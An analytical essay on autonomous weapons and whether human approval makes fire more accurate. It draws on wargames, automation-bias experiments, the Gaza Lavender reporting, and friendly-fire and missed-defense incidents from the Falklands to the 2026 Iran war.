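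Schelling's remedy was to make forces harder to destroy. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a 1960 magazine article, he wanted strategic forces that would not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm. He was writing about nuclear weapons, but the point also applies to ships and missile batteries. A force that can still fight after being hit first has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning, and its enemy has less to gain by attacking.

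### Machines responding to machines

When both sides' weapons fire without human approval, a mistake by one side may trigger the other side's weapons before anyone in charge knows about it. Scharre calls this a "flash war" in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices fell nearly 9 percent within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. Prices recovered within the hour, but a flash war could leave ships destroyed and crews dead. Work had a similar worry, despite his question about Terminators. In Breaking Defense (2017), he said that nobody had yet connected enough AI systems to see how they would interact.

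Researchers at RAND used a wargame to explore this. *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) describes a future in which China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all sides have autonomous weapons. The designers had wondered whether robots might just destroy one another while nobody cared, but the fighting spread until people died. Yuna Wong, who worked on the game, said it was a different game after that. The machines escalated in ways the players had not expected and couldn't manage.

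*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in a wargame. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their weapons to show resolve. That is a dangerous way to send a message, because it makes an accident more likely when both sides are most nervous. The researchers thought machines would probably be worse than people at recognizing an opponent's attempts to de-escalate. They also found that crewed forces might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones.

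This was a single exploratory game, and its rules determined how the imaginary machines behaved. It shows one way escalation could happen, but not how likely it is.

Larger games give some idea of what people would choose. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts in 48 teams advise an American president during a crisis near Taiwan and set the rules for a new AI weapon. They told some teams that the weapon was very accurate and others that it was less accurate, and found no effect on the teams' choices. With about 24 teams in each group, they could have missed a modest effect. But the competitive argument depends on accuracy, so it is worrying that the experts didn't clearly respond to it.

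In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing the Chinese side in a related game at the Hoover Institution. The game featured a new system that could coordinate the defenses of every ship in the region and had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests. All the groups kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. This is some evidence that leaders don't automatically give up human approval under pressure, although the players were in a conference room, not a real crisis. The script then had the system malfunction and kill Americans anyway, so the game doesn't test whether approval prevents accidents.

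The Forge's *Autonomous and automated weapon systems and traditional dynamics of conflict escalation* summarizes the view that these weapons reduce escalation because they put fewer soldiers at risk. A government that loses a drone doesn't have to answer for a soldier's death. The RAND game is consistent with this view, since the mood changed when people died. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* found that the balance of AI capabilities between rivals was unlikely to affect people's perception of escalation risk.

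Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks there is too little evidence to settle the question for nuclear crises. Fast conventional wars might lead governments to loosen their control over nuclear weapons because they fear losing before they can decide. But leaders also want to control escalation, and armed forces want weapons that work. He expects the most dangerous choices from states that doubt their nuclear forces would survive a first strike, a view close to Schelling's.

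Automatic defense against missiles carries much less of this danger. A ship's last-defense gun reaches only a few kilometers, and when it works as intended it destroys missiles already fired, so guns on opposing ships have nothing to shoot at until one side attacks. They also help the ships survive a first strike, so the enemy has less to gain by launching one. Nasu and Korpela treat automatic surface-to-air missiles as a precedent for autonomous weapons generally, but the precedent is weaker for weapons that can reach crewed aircraft and ships. The system in Keating's game was also supposed to be defensive, and it started a crisis because it could fire on a ship with people aboard.

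## Does a human check make fire more accurate?

The more wrong shots operators would have stopped, the more a force loses by removing them from the decision to fire. An approval delay gives the enemy the same extra time to shoot first whether the operator studies the picture or presses the button out of habit, so the delay helps only if the operator catches errors.

Suppose a gun turret selects 100 targets for an operator to approve, and eight of them are wrong. An operator who catches half of these errors prevents four wrong shots. If the operator also refuses one in 20 of the correct shots, the force loses four or five chances to hit a real enemy. Researchers have measured both kinds of mistake, mostly with students and volunteers at computer screens.

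### Approval or veto

In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues had 41 people supervise four simulated drones searching for soldiers along possible convoy routes. In each five-minute mission, the drones photographed soldiers, and participants had to make sure a map showed each one correctly as friendly, enemy or neutral. The drones missed about 8 percent of the targets and mislabeled about 8 percent of those they found. Participants knew to expect roughly this many mistakes.

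Everyone flew one mission under each of four arrangements. At the end of each mission, they had to choose a route with no enemies on it.

| Arrangement | Targets correctly identified | Workload score | Wrong route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person labels every target | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 of 41 |
| The drone suggests a label | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 of 41 |
| The drone picks a label and the person must confirm it | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 of 41 |
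| The drone labels the target and the person can change it | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 of 41 |

The last two rows correspond to a human in the loop and a human on the loop. Total accuracy was almost the same in both, and the difference could easily be chance. But when participants only had a veto, they corrected the fewest wrong labels and found the fewest targets that the drones had missed. Their total accuracy stayed high because most of the labels they didn't look at were right anyway.

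By the study's count, the drones alone would have found and correctly labeled 22 of 26 targets, or 85 percent. People who did all the labeling themselves scored about the same. Combining the two added roughly four percentage points, a small gain. Participants had five minutes for 24 photographs, or 12.5 seconds each, and also had to watch four live video feeds. None of them had to decide whether to shoot, and more than half had no experience with drones.

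Armed forces are interested in the veto because it lets one operator handle more machines. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* cites earlier experiments in which operators who approved each action could control four or five vehicles, and only those who stepped in by exception could control many more. Operators gain this capacity by checking individual decisions less often.

### When the machine is wrong

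Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured it in 236 U.S. Army cadets at West Point. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. After answering, they usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university and taken the same test in 2022.

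In the easier rounds, the picture showed everything needed for a correct answer. Across all the trials with AI advice in these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 percent and the public in 9 percent. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimate about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill.

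The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The public made little distinction. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' better results, but they can't show that it does. The cadets were better from the start, getting 77 percent right during practice against the public's 52 percent, which is hardly better than guessing.

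The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates distrust of the machine, because the number of trials involved suggests that it includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Distrust does occur, however. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* disregarded correct data from its own combat system and shot down an airliner.

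People did much worse when they had less information. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had 135 people take part in a simulated drone campaign. In each of 12 rounds, the participant saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as showing either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember which it had been. A robot gave its own classification, and the participant could reconsider before deciding whether to fire a missile.

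The robot's answers were random, though the participants didn't know this. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58 percent of the time. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 percent before they heard the robot to 54 percent afterward. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

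Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to imitate real targeting, but it resembles the position of an operator who has only a blurred, labelled image to consult. Participants could think for as long as they liked, but this didn't help because the image no longer contained the answer, whereas the cadets could look at the wings again.

Operators may check a weapon's requests to fire less carefully when the weapon is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If a weapon is right 99 times in 100, its operator will see about 99 good requests for every bad one, and may have stopped looking closely by the time the bad one arrives.

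### How many seconds does a check need?

None of these experiments varied the time limit alone. Kahn and colleagues varied it together with how much of the aircraft was visible, so their results can't show how many more errors people catch with ten seconds than with seven.

A simple model can show the general problem. Suppose an operator who was looking elsewhere needs three seconds to find the target on the screen and understand the question, and catches no errors in that time. After that, the share of errors caught after T seconds is

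1 − e^(−(T−3)/10)

so the operator has caught half of them by about the tenth second. The next table sets this beside the chance of winning a duel between evenly matched sides when the enemy is already shooting. The catch rates are invented for illustration.

| Wait for approval | Errors caught | Chance of winning, kill rates of 0.1 per second | Chance of winning, kill rates of 0.01 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
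| None | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 seconds | 0% | 37% | 49% |
| 5 seconds | 18% | 30% | 48% |
| 10 seconds | 50% | 18% | 45% |
| 30 seconds | 93% | 2% | 37% |

Waiting is a disadvantage from the first second, but a human check can prevent wrong shots only once the operator has understood what is on the screen. A three-second approval here is therefore worse than none, because it loses fights and catches no mistakes. It may even lead to more wrong shots if a commander sends the weapon into a crowded area believing that someone is checking its targets.

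In the slower fight, a ten-second check catches half the errors at a loss of five percentage points. The same check loses 32 points in the faster fight, where a force would do better to check before the shooting starts or accept automatic fire than to ask for a hurried approval.

Three seconds can be enough to review a request to fire if the operator has already been watching the target, because most of the checking is done before the request arrives. Accuracy depends on the time spent studying the target, and much of that can come before the weapon is ready.

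### Twenty seconds per name in Gaza

The best-known example of a hurried check in war is Israel's use of software called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. One source quoted by Longreads (2024) reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the person was male, and called the human role a "rubber stamp". According to Fortune (2024), the officers said Lavender had listed as many as 37,000 people and the military knew the system was only 90 percent accurate. Fortune could not verify these accounts.

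The Israeli military rejects this description. In its reply to the *Guardian*, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected harm to civilians. The two accounts disagree about what the human did, but Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds them partly compatible, because in both the software helps first and a person decides afterward.

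Later reporting supports parts of each account. A *Washington Post* investigation, which the NZ Herald republished in December 2024, found that vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. But it also reported that Lavender gave each person a percentage score for how likely he was to be a militant, which contradicts the military's statement. Two people familiar with the work said the military had cut the number of human sources needed to confirm a name from two to one when the war began. Another said that at times the only confirmation required was that the target was male.

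Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation when they argue that early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that targeting errors came from how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. That may be true of the usual procedure, but the investigation also describes soldiers who attacked people on Lavender's list with no corroboration. So a 20-second check may have been normal for some officers at some stage of the war and unusual for others. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't settle this without access to the systems, but concludes from the available evidence that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

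If some officers did check only that the target was male, the speed of the check was a secondary problem. Confirming a man's sex, however long it takes, will not reveal that the software has confused him with someone else or that he left Hamas years ago. If one name in ten was wrong, nearly all the wrongly listed men would have passed the check.

The first-shot advantage doesn't explain the hurry, because a suspect at home with his family poses no immediate threat to the aircraft overhead. He might leave before the strike, but the attacker's survival doesn't depend on a quick decision.

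The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence source who said that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". Whether it was feasible depends on how thorough the review had to be. The *Post* reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting operation early in the war. If they had shared 37,000 names equally, spending five minutes on each name would have taken each soldier about ten hours, and spending five hours on each would have taken more than 600. The military could therefore have checked each name for much longer than 20 seconds, but it could not have fully investigated everyone on the list without slowing the campaign.

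### Checking a machine's battle plans

In the U.S. Air Force's DASH 2 trial, software produced attack plans far faster than staff did, but official accounts differ on how many of its plans were usable.

Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, 70 percent of its recommendations were valid, and one change to the algorithm would have raised the share above 90 percent. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, sounded more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future. The errors were subtle, such as overlooking which sensors work in which weather.

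Both accounts could be true, because the staff may have made just as many mistakes. Henley gives no separate accuracy figure for the staff. In DASH 3, where the best software clearly beat the staff on accuracy, the organizers saw no hallucinations (outputs the software had made up). But Henley also reports that the simulation could not fully include weather, and people announced effects such as airfield closures by hand. DASH 3 was therefore a poor test of whether the software had stopped making the kind of mistake Claude described.

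The number of solutions makes checking harder. Two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At two minutes per solution, an officer would need more than 200 hours to check one company's work. It is more practical to check only the few plans a commander might use, and to give the reviewer the weather forecast and weapons data with them, because memory is unreliable. The colonel in charge of DASH 3 told Breaking Defense that people often forgot or misremembered details from a briefing of about 20 pages, while the best software retained everything.

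### Are people the problem?

Some scholars think the human check would be unreliable even with more time. Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and stays calm. Heller expects autonomous weapons eventually to obey the laws of war better than real soldiers do.

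Part of his evidence comes from experiments in which people see a man holding either a gun or a harmless object and must decide as fast as possible whether to shoot. In one series, participants mistakenly shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. They told the objects apart equally well in both cases but needed less certainty to shoot a Black man. In a similar test, American military cadets mistook tools for weapons more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.

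More time and experience don't necessarily solve the problem. Heller describes a 1993 study of naval officers who judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six scenarios of 18 minutes each. They gave more weight to evidence that supported their conclusions, remembered it better, and didn't account enough for how reliable each source was. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

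Heller thinks operators of autonomous weapons may also trust the machine too much or too little, and can't stay fully alert for hours in case it picks a target. He would therefore have people make the important decisions before the battle, when they have time to think and nobody is shooting at them. They would choose a lawful target or type of target and certify that the weapon can attack it at least as accurately as soldiers could. This is a good argument for careful preparation, and the crews of Aegis ships already work this way. But people who approve a type of target in advance can't know whether civilians will be near it when the weapon attacks.

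Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that Heller compares real people with an ideal machine. Some of his evidence that machines are accurate comes from companies that sell them. One accuracy figure of nearly 95 percent comes from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Conditions in a war zone are harder for a sensor, because there is smoke and rubble and enemies try to fool it.

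Even a detector that really was 95 percent accurate could be dangerous. Suppose ten people in a crowd of 1,000 carry guns, and the detector is right about 95 percent of the armed people and 95 percent of the unarmed ones. It will flag nine or ten people with guns and about 50 without, so about five of every six people it flags will be unarmed. Heller's list of human failings includes ignoring base rates, such as the small share of people in this crowd who are armed, and a weapon that fired at everyone its detector flagged would make the same mistake.

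Schwarz and Renic don't have much faith in hurried approval either. They describe American operators using targeting software who may have to authorize as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. They also object on moral grounds to autonomous killing, however accurate, because a machine can't understand what it means to take a life.

Neither side has enough evidence to show whether a human check makes fire more accurate. Heller shows that people make serious mistakes, and Schwarz and Renic show that his figures for machines are weak. Settling the question would require testing people alone, machines alone and the two together on the same realistic targets. Rebensky and colleagues did roughly this on a small scale in a drone experiment, and people and machines together performed best.

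### Where a person can help

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made in August 2009 while leading a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan. They were 20 hours into a firefight, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorized them to fire. They fired on the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded.

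Ramos concludes that people should still make such decisions. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work over the open ocean, at high altitude and in controlled airspace, where there is little to confuse a sensor. He rules them out for close ground combat, because soldiers there have to judge intentions. A child crouching beside a road could be playing, hurt, hiding or planting a bomb. He thinks more data and computing power won't give a machine the judgment to tell which.

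Ramos's own story doesn't prove this, since he was the human check and the check failed. He also doesn't compare human and machine performance in close combat, and Heller would point out that a frightened soldier could misjudge the child too. But Ramos also thinks that software that combined the sensor reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. That supports giving the person who approves the shot another source of information, because in his case several reports pointed the same way and still led him to the wrong place.

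His distinction between clear and cluttered surroundings is sound even if machines improve faster than he expects. A reviewer can only catch errors the machine makes, and it makes fewer where few things resemble the target. The kind of target also matters. An incoming missile is dangerous whoever fired it, but a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer guarding his animals or a fighter trying to surrender.

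| Decision | Surroundings | Target | What a human check can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot down a missile approaching a ship | Usually clear | Object | Little, unless friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby |
| Shoot down a quadcopter over a fuel depot | Some clutter | Object of unknown ownership | A lot, if the operator can ask who is flying it |
| Bomb an aircraft parked on an airfield | Cluttered | Object with people around it | A warning about bystanders or decoys, if the picture is recent |
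| Shoot a man with a rifle in a town | Cluttered | Person | Potentially the most, if there is time to watch what he does |
| Bomb a man whose name is on a list | Often a home | Person | Almost nothing without separate intelligence about him |

In each case, the value of the check also depends on whether the reviewer has information the machine lacks. An officer who sees only the track and label on a radar screen can notice that they look odd, but can't tell whether the radar has mistaken one aircraft for another. A second radar, a radio call to the pilot or a flight schedule might reveal the mistake. At the fuel depot, a call to the neighboring unit could do more to prevent a wrong shot than another minute watching the turret's camera feed.

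## What happened when crews fired too late or too soon?

Official inquiries found that the crews in two of the best-known cases of firing too late, the British destroyer HMS *Sheffield* and the American frigate USS *Stark*, were not waiting for permission.

### Too late

On May 4, 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine jets fired sea-skimming Exocet missiles at a group of British ships. The crew of the destroyer HMS *Glasgow* detected the jets' radar and radioed a warning, but controllers on the carrier *Invincible* dismissed it because they had already heard several false alarms. On another destroyer, HMS *Sheffield*, the air-defense officer was having coffee in the wardroom, and his assistant had also left the operations room. The ship's satellite transmissions were blocking the receiver that should have detected the jets.

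*Sheffield*'s crew had several minutes between *Glasgow*'s warning and the missile's impact. The Royal Navy's board of inquiry found that the air-defense officer returned to his post but didn't believe the jets could reach the ship. Nobody called the captain, sent the crew to action stations or fired chaff, the clouds of metal strips that lure a missile off course. Officers on the bridge saw the missile in its last seconds but were too "mesmerised" to warn anyone. The attack killed 20 people, and the ship later sank.

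A faster decision would probably have helped *Sheffield*, since *Glasgow*'s crew heard the same signal and fired chaff. But *Sheffield*'s officers could have fired chaff without asking anyone for approval. An automatic gun might also have saved the ship, but it didn't carry one, and someone would have had to switch the gun on.

The frigate *Stark* carried a Phalanx anti-missile gun, but it was on standby on May 17, 1987. The ship was in the Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. An American radar plane had tracked an Iraqi jet for about an hour, and *Stark*'s own radar picked it up roughly ten minutes before the first missile hit. Iraqi jets often flew there, and the crew didn't expect one to attack. A sailor offered to radio a warning, but the officer in charge of the watch told him to wait. The jet turned toward the ship about four minutes before the hit and fired the first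 of two Exocet missiles about two minutes later. A lookout saw the first missile only seconds before impact. The missiles killed 37 sailors.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's investigation, concluded that the rules of engagement allowed the captain to fire on a threatening aircraft before being hit. The captain was away from the operations room in the final minutes, and the watch did not ask him or any headquarters for permission to shoot. Turning on the Phalanx might not have been enough, because it stood near the stern and the ship's structure blocked its view of the missiles coming from ahead. The crew would also have had to turn the ship, but four minutes was enough time to do both.

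The deadliest attack on American soldiers in the 2026 Iran war followed a similar pattern. On March 1, an Iranian drone hit a command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial harbor in Kuwait, and killed six soldiers. According to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Army review found that radar had not detected the drone and no alarm had sounded. Nobody could therefore have fired at it sooner. About 20 minutes before the strike, a loudspeaker had announced that it was safe to leave the bunkers. The review also concluded that the Army had made every effort to protect the soldiers, which some of them dispute. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that a major who survived has told Congress the post had "no dedicated protection" against such drones.

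In all three attacks, the approval delay in the duel formulas was zero. The attacker won because it had a long detection lead or because the defenders did not act on the warning they had.

Waiting for permission does kill people in other kinds of fighting. On September 8, 2009, insurgents ambushed Afghan troops and their American advisers near the village of Ganjgal, in eastern Afghanistan. The advisers could see where the fire was coming from and called repeatedly for artillery. Officers at a headquarters miles away refused most of the requests, partly because they feared hitting civilians, and helicopters took more than an hour to arrive. Five Americans and several Afghans died. Military investigators found that poor leadership at the headquarters contributed directly to the deaths. A faster answer would probably have saved lives. But headquarters could have left the decision to the advisers,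 who were already looking at the enemy.

### An airliner over the Gulf

After the attack on *Stark*, the Navy told its captains that they did not have to wait to be hit before firing. Less than 14 months later, on July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard.

The cruiser was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The crew labeled it an F-14 fighter after an operator linked it to a military identification signal, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground. They radioed repeated warnings, mostly on a military frequency the airliner could not receive. Crew members then told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, although the cruiser's Aegis system had recorded it climbing the whole time.

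The airliner was in the air for about seven minutes. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation found that Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat. Rogers had told his superior that he meant to shoot an approaching F-14, and the superior agreed on condition that he warn it first. Both men therefore approved the shot based on the same wrong description of the aircraft.

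A slower decision could have prevented this if someone had used the time to read the altitude again. *Vincennes* fired when the airliner was roughly ten miles away. At the airliner's speed of about 380 knots, waiting another ten seconds would have brought it one nautical mile closer. The captain of USS *Sides*, a frigate nearby, later wrote that he had seen the airliner climbing and decided it was no threat. Fogarty thought stress and expectation had led the *Vincennes* crew to interpret what they saw as the attack they feared.

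An automatic system might have done better or worse. Aegis recorded the altitude correctly, but software that relied on the mistaken fighter label and the lack of a reply could still have fired.

### Patriot in 2003

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew. Patriot's software had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an identification query and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed.

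Britain's board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defense. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, which made them too broad for the threat from Iraq. The crew's training had focused on recognizing general threats and spent too little time on spotting false alarms. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't easily ask anyone else about the track. The board concluded that if the crew had held their fire, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

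This is the clearest case in which waiting would have saved lives. Waiting would have been a risk for the battery, since the track might have been a real missile aimed at its radar, but real missiles were rare. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later calculated that there were about 4,000 friendly aircraft flights for every Iraqi ballistic missile. At that ratio, software that mistakes one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile produces about one false alarm for every real missile. The panel described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and said the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

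On April 2, ten days after the loss of the Tornado, another Patriot battery killed the pilot of a U.S. Navy F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), crews had kept their launchers on standby since the Tornado so that no missile could launch until a person acted. When this battery's screen showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, its headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". In Scharre's account, the crew obeyed, but the battery was still in automatic mode and fired at once, without anyone making a separate decision to shoot. A short pause for confirmation might have exposed the false track, and would at least have kept the order to ready the launchers from causing a launch.

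American pilots were also wary of Patriot by then. On March 24, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot thought he was under attack and fired a missile at the radar, but no one died.

A crew can misread an order even when no automatic mode is involved. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* describes an exercise in October 1992 in which the American carrier *Saratoga* launched two missiles at a Turkish ship about three miles away. The missiles hit the ship's bridge 17 seconds later and killed five people, including the captain. Officers had woken the missile crew for a surprise drill without telling all of them it was a drill, and some mistook a practice order for a real one, though there was no enemy and no need to hurry.

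### *Gettysburg* and the Red Sea

The U.S. Navy's most recent full inquiry into a ship firing on friendly aircraft concerns the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*. In the early hours of December 22, 2024, the cruiser was guarding the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The carrier's jets had attacked the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been firing on ships there, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected.

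Two F/A-18s were returning to the carrier. According to Military Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), *Gettysburg*'s watch thought all friendly aircraft had already landed and had marked these two as "unknown". The crew took them for Houthi anti-ship missiles, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. A radar plane overhead was also having radar trouble.

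The electronic systems that should have prevented the mistake were also unreliable. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working.

The captain decided to fire, and the cruiser launched two missiles within about a minute. The first jet's crew watched a missile turn toward them and ejected just before it hit. The second crew tried to outrun the other missile, which passed one or two plane lengths behind them after its motor burned out. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but never fired at it. All four aviators survived.

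Investigators found that people across the carrier group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the incident, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites as causes too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", which means subordinates and colleagues did not speak up firmly enough. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group.

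A slower first shot would have helped if the crew had used the time to ask the carrier which jets were still in the air. After the first shot, the group needed to act faster. An aviator radioed, "Stop shooting at us", but according to Military Times, the officer running the carrier group's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. *Gettysburg* had launched the second missile long before then, and the second jet survived by luck. If the ship had been firing automatically under human supervision, a supervisor that slow would not have saved the jet either.

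The identification equipment would have been just as faulty if the ship had fired automatically. Navy officers told TWZ that the software fault behind part of the problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million on fixing Aegis. A captain who knows that his equipment is faulty can demand more evidence before firing. The investigators faulted *Gettysburg*'s captain because he could have known about the problem.

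Another ship in the same campaign came close to firing too late. On January 30, 2024, a Houthi cruise missile got within about a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it, according to American officials quoted by CNN. At that range the gun had only seconds to fire, so it had to be ready in advance. The following month, a German warship mistakenly fired at an American Reaper drone. The missiles missed because of a technical fault, according to an account carried by Ubiratã Online.

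By the time of the *Gettysburg* incident, the Houthis had tried to attack the U.S. Navy more than 200 times. Crews clearly can defend themselves under this pressure for months. How often they nearly shot at a friendly aircraft but stopped is not public, so nobody outside the Navy can say how well their checks usually work.

### Friendly fire in the Iran war

American forces and their allies have shot down at least four American fighters during the war that began on February 28, 2026. Three were F-15Es that came down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. on March 2. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the first official statement, blamed Kuwaiti air defenses and said all six crew members had ejected safely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* later cited people who suspected at least one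 Kuwaiti fighter, and TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that a single Kuwaiti pilot shot down all three.

The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) repeats a source's explanation that Kuwaiti forces were on edge after the deadly drone strike at Port Shuaiba. That may be true, but the drone had hit about 21 hours earlier, so the pilot was not reacting in the immediate aftermath. TWZ found the shootdown especially strange because it happened within visual range, where the pilot might have recognized the jets. He also fired three missiles, which gave him two chances to reconsider. We don't yet know how many seconds he had or what his controllers told him, so nobody can say whether a delay would have helped.

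The fourth loss came on December 4, when an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* quotes CENTCOM's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", the Pentagon's new term for "friendly fire". The pilot survived. According to Anews' *US military probes possible friendly fire in F-16 crash* (2026), an official told *The New York Times* that a second F-16 may have locked onto the jet by mistake while it was trying to intercept an Iranian cruise missile.

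Near misses of this kind have been common there, an American official told CNN. In The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing*, the official explains that pilots have to fly close to drones and missiles to shoot them down, which makes it "hard to tell what's what". A pause might help, but it might also let the missile through to a ship. Sharing each jet's position more reliably would make a wrong shot less likely without adding that danger.

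### Eight hours over Kabul

On August 29, 2021, during the evacuation from Kabul's airport, American drone crews followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours and still killed the wrong people. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at an airport gate. The crews had intelligence warnings of another attack involving a white Corolla, and they saw the driver stop at a building they suspected and load containers they took for explosives.

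The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and the containers held water. The commander of the team controlling the drones approved a strike after Ahmadi parked in the courtyard of his home. It killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. Each stop on Ahmadi's route looked suspicious to people who already thought he was a bomber, so another eight hours of watching might only have added apparent evidence against him. The inspector general also found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, though easy to miss in real time. He recommended putting someone in the room whose job is to challenge the team's conclusions.

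Those last two minutes mattered more than the preceding hours. A short delay to check the picture for bystanders could have saved lives, even if everyone still believed the car held a bomb. The commander thought the airport faced an urgent threat, but the car was stationary about two miles away.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard compound that the United States was attacking. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that in May the head of Central Command acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. The Pentagon had not released the inquiry by mid-October, and *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November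 midterms* (The Straits Times) says officials meant to hold it until after the elections. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from unnamed officials and satellite pictures.

The best-supported finding is that the target data were old. The building had once been part of the military compound. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and later images show public entrances, a painted sports field and pink and blue walls. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled the building a military target in the data it passed to Central Command.

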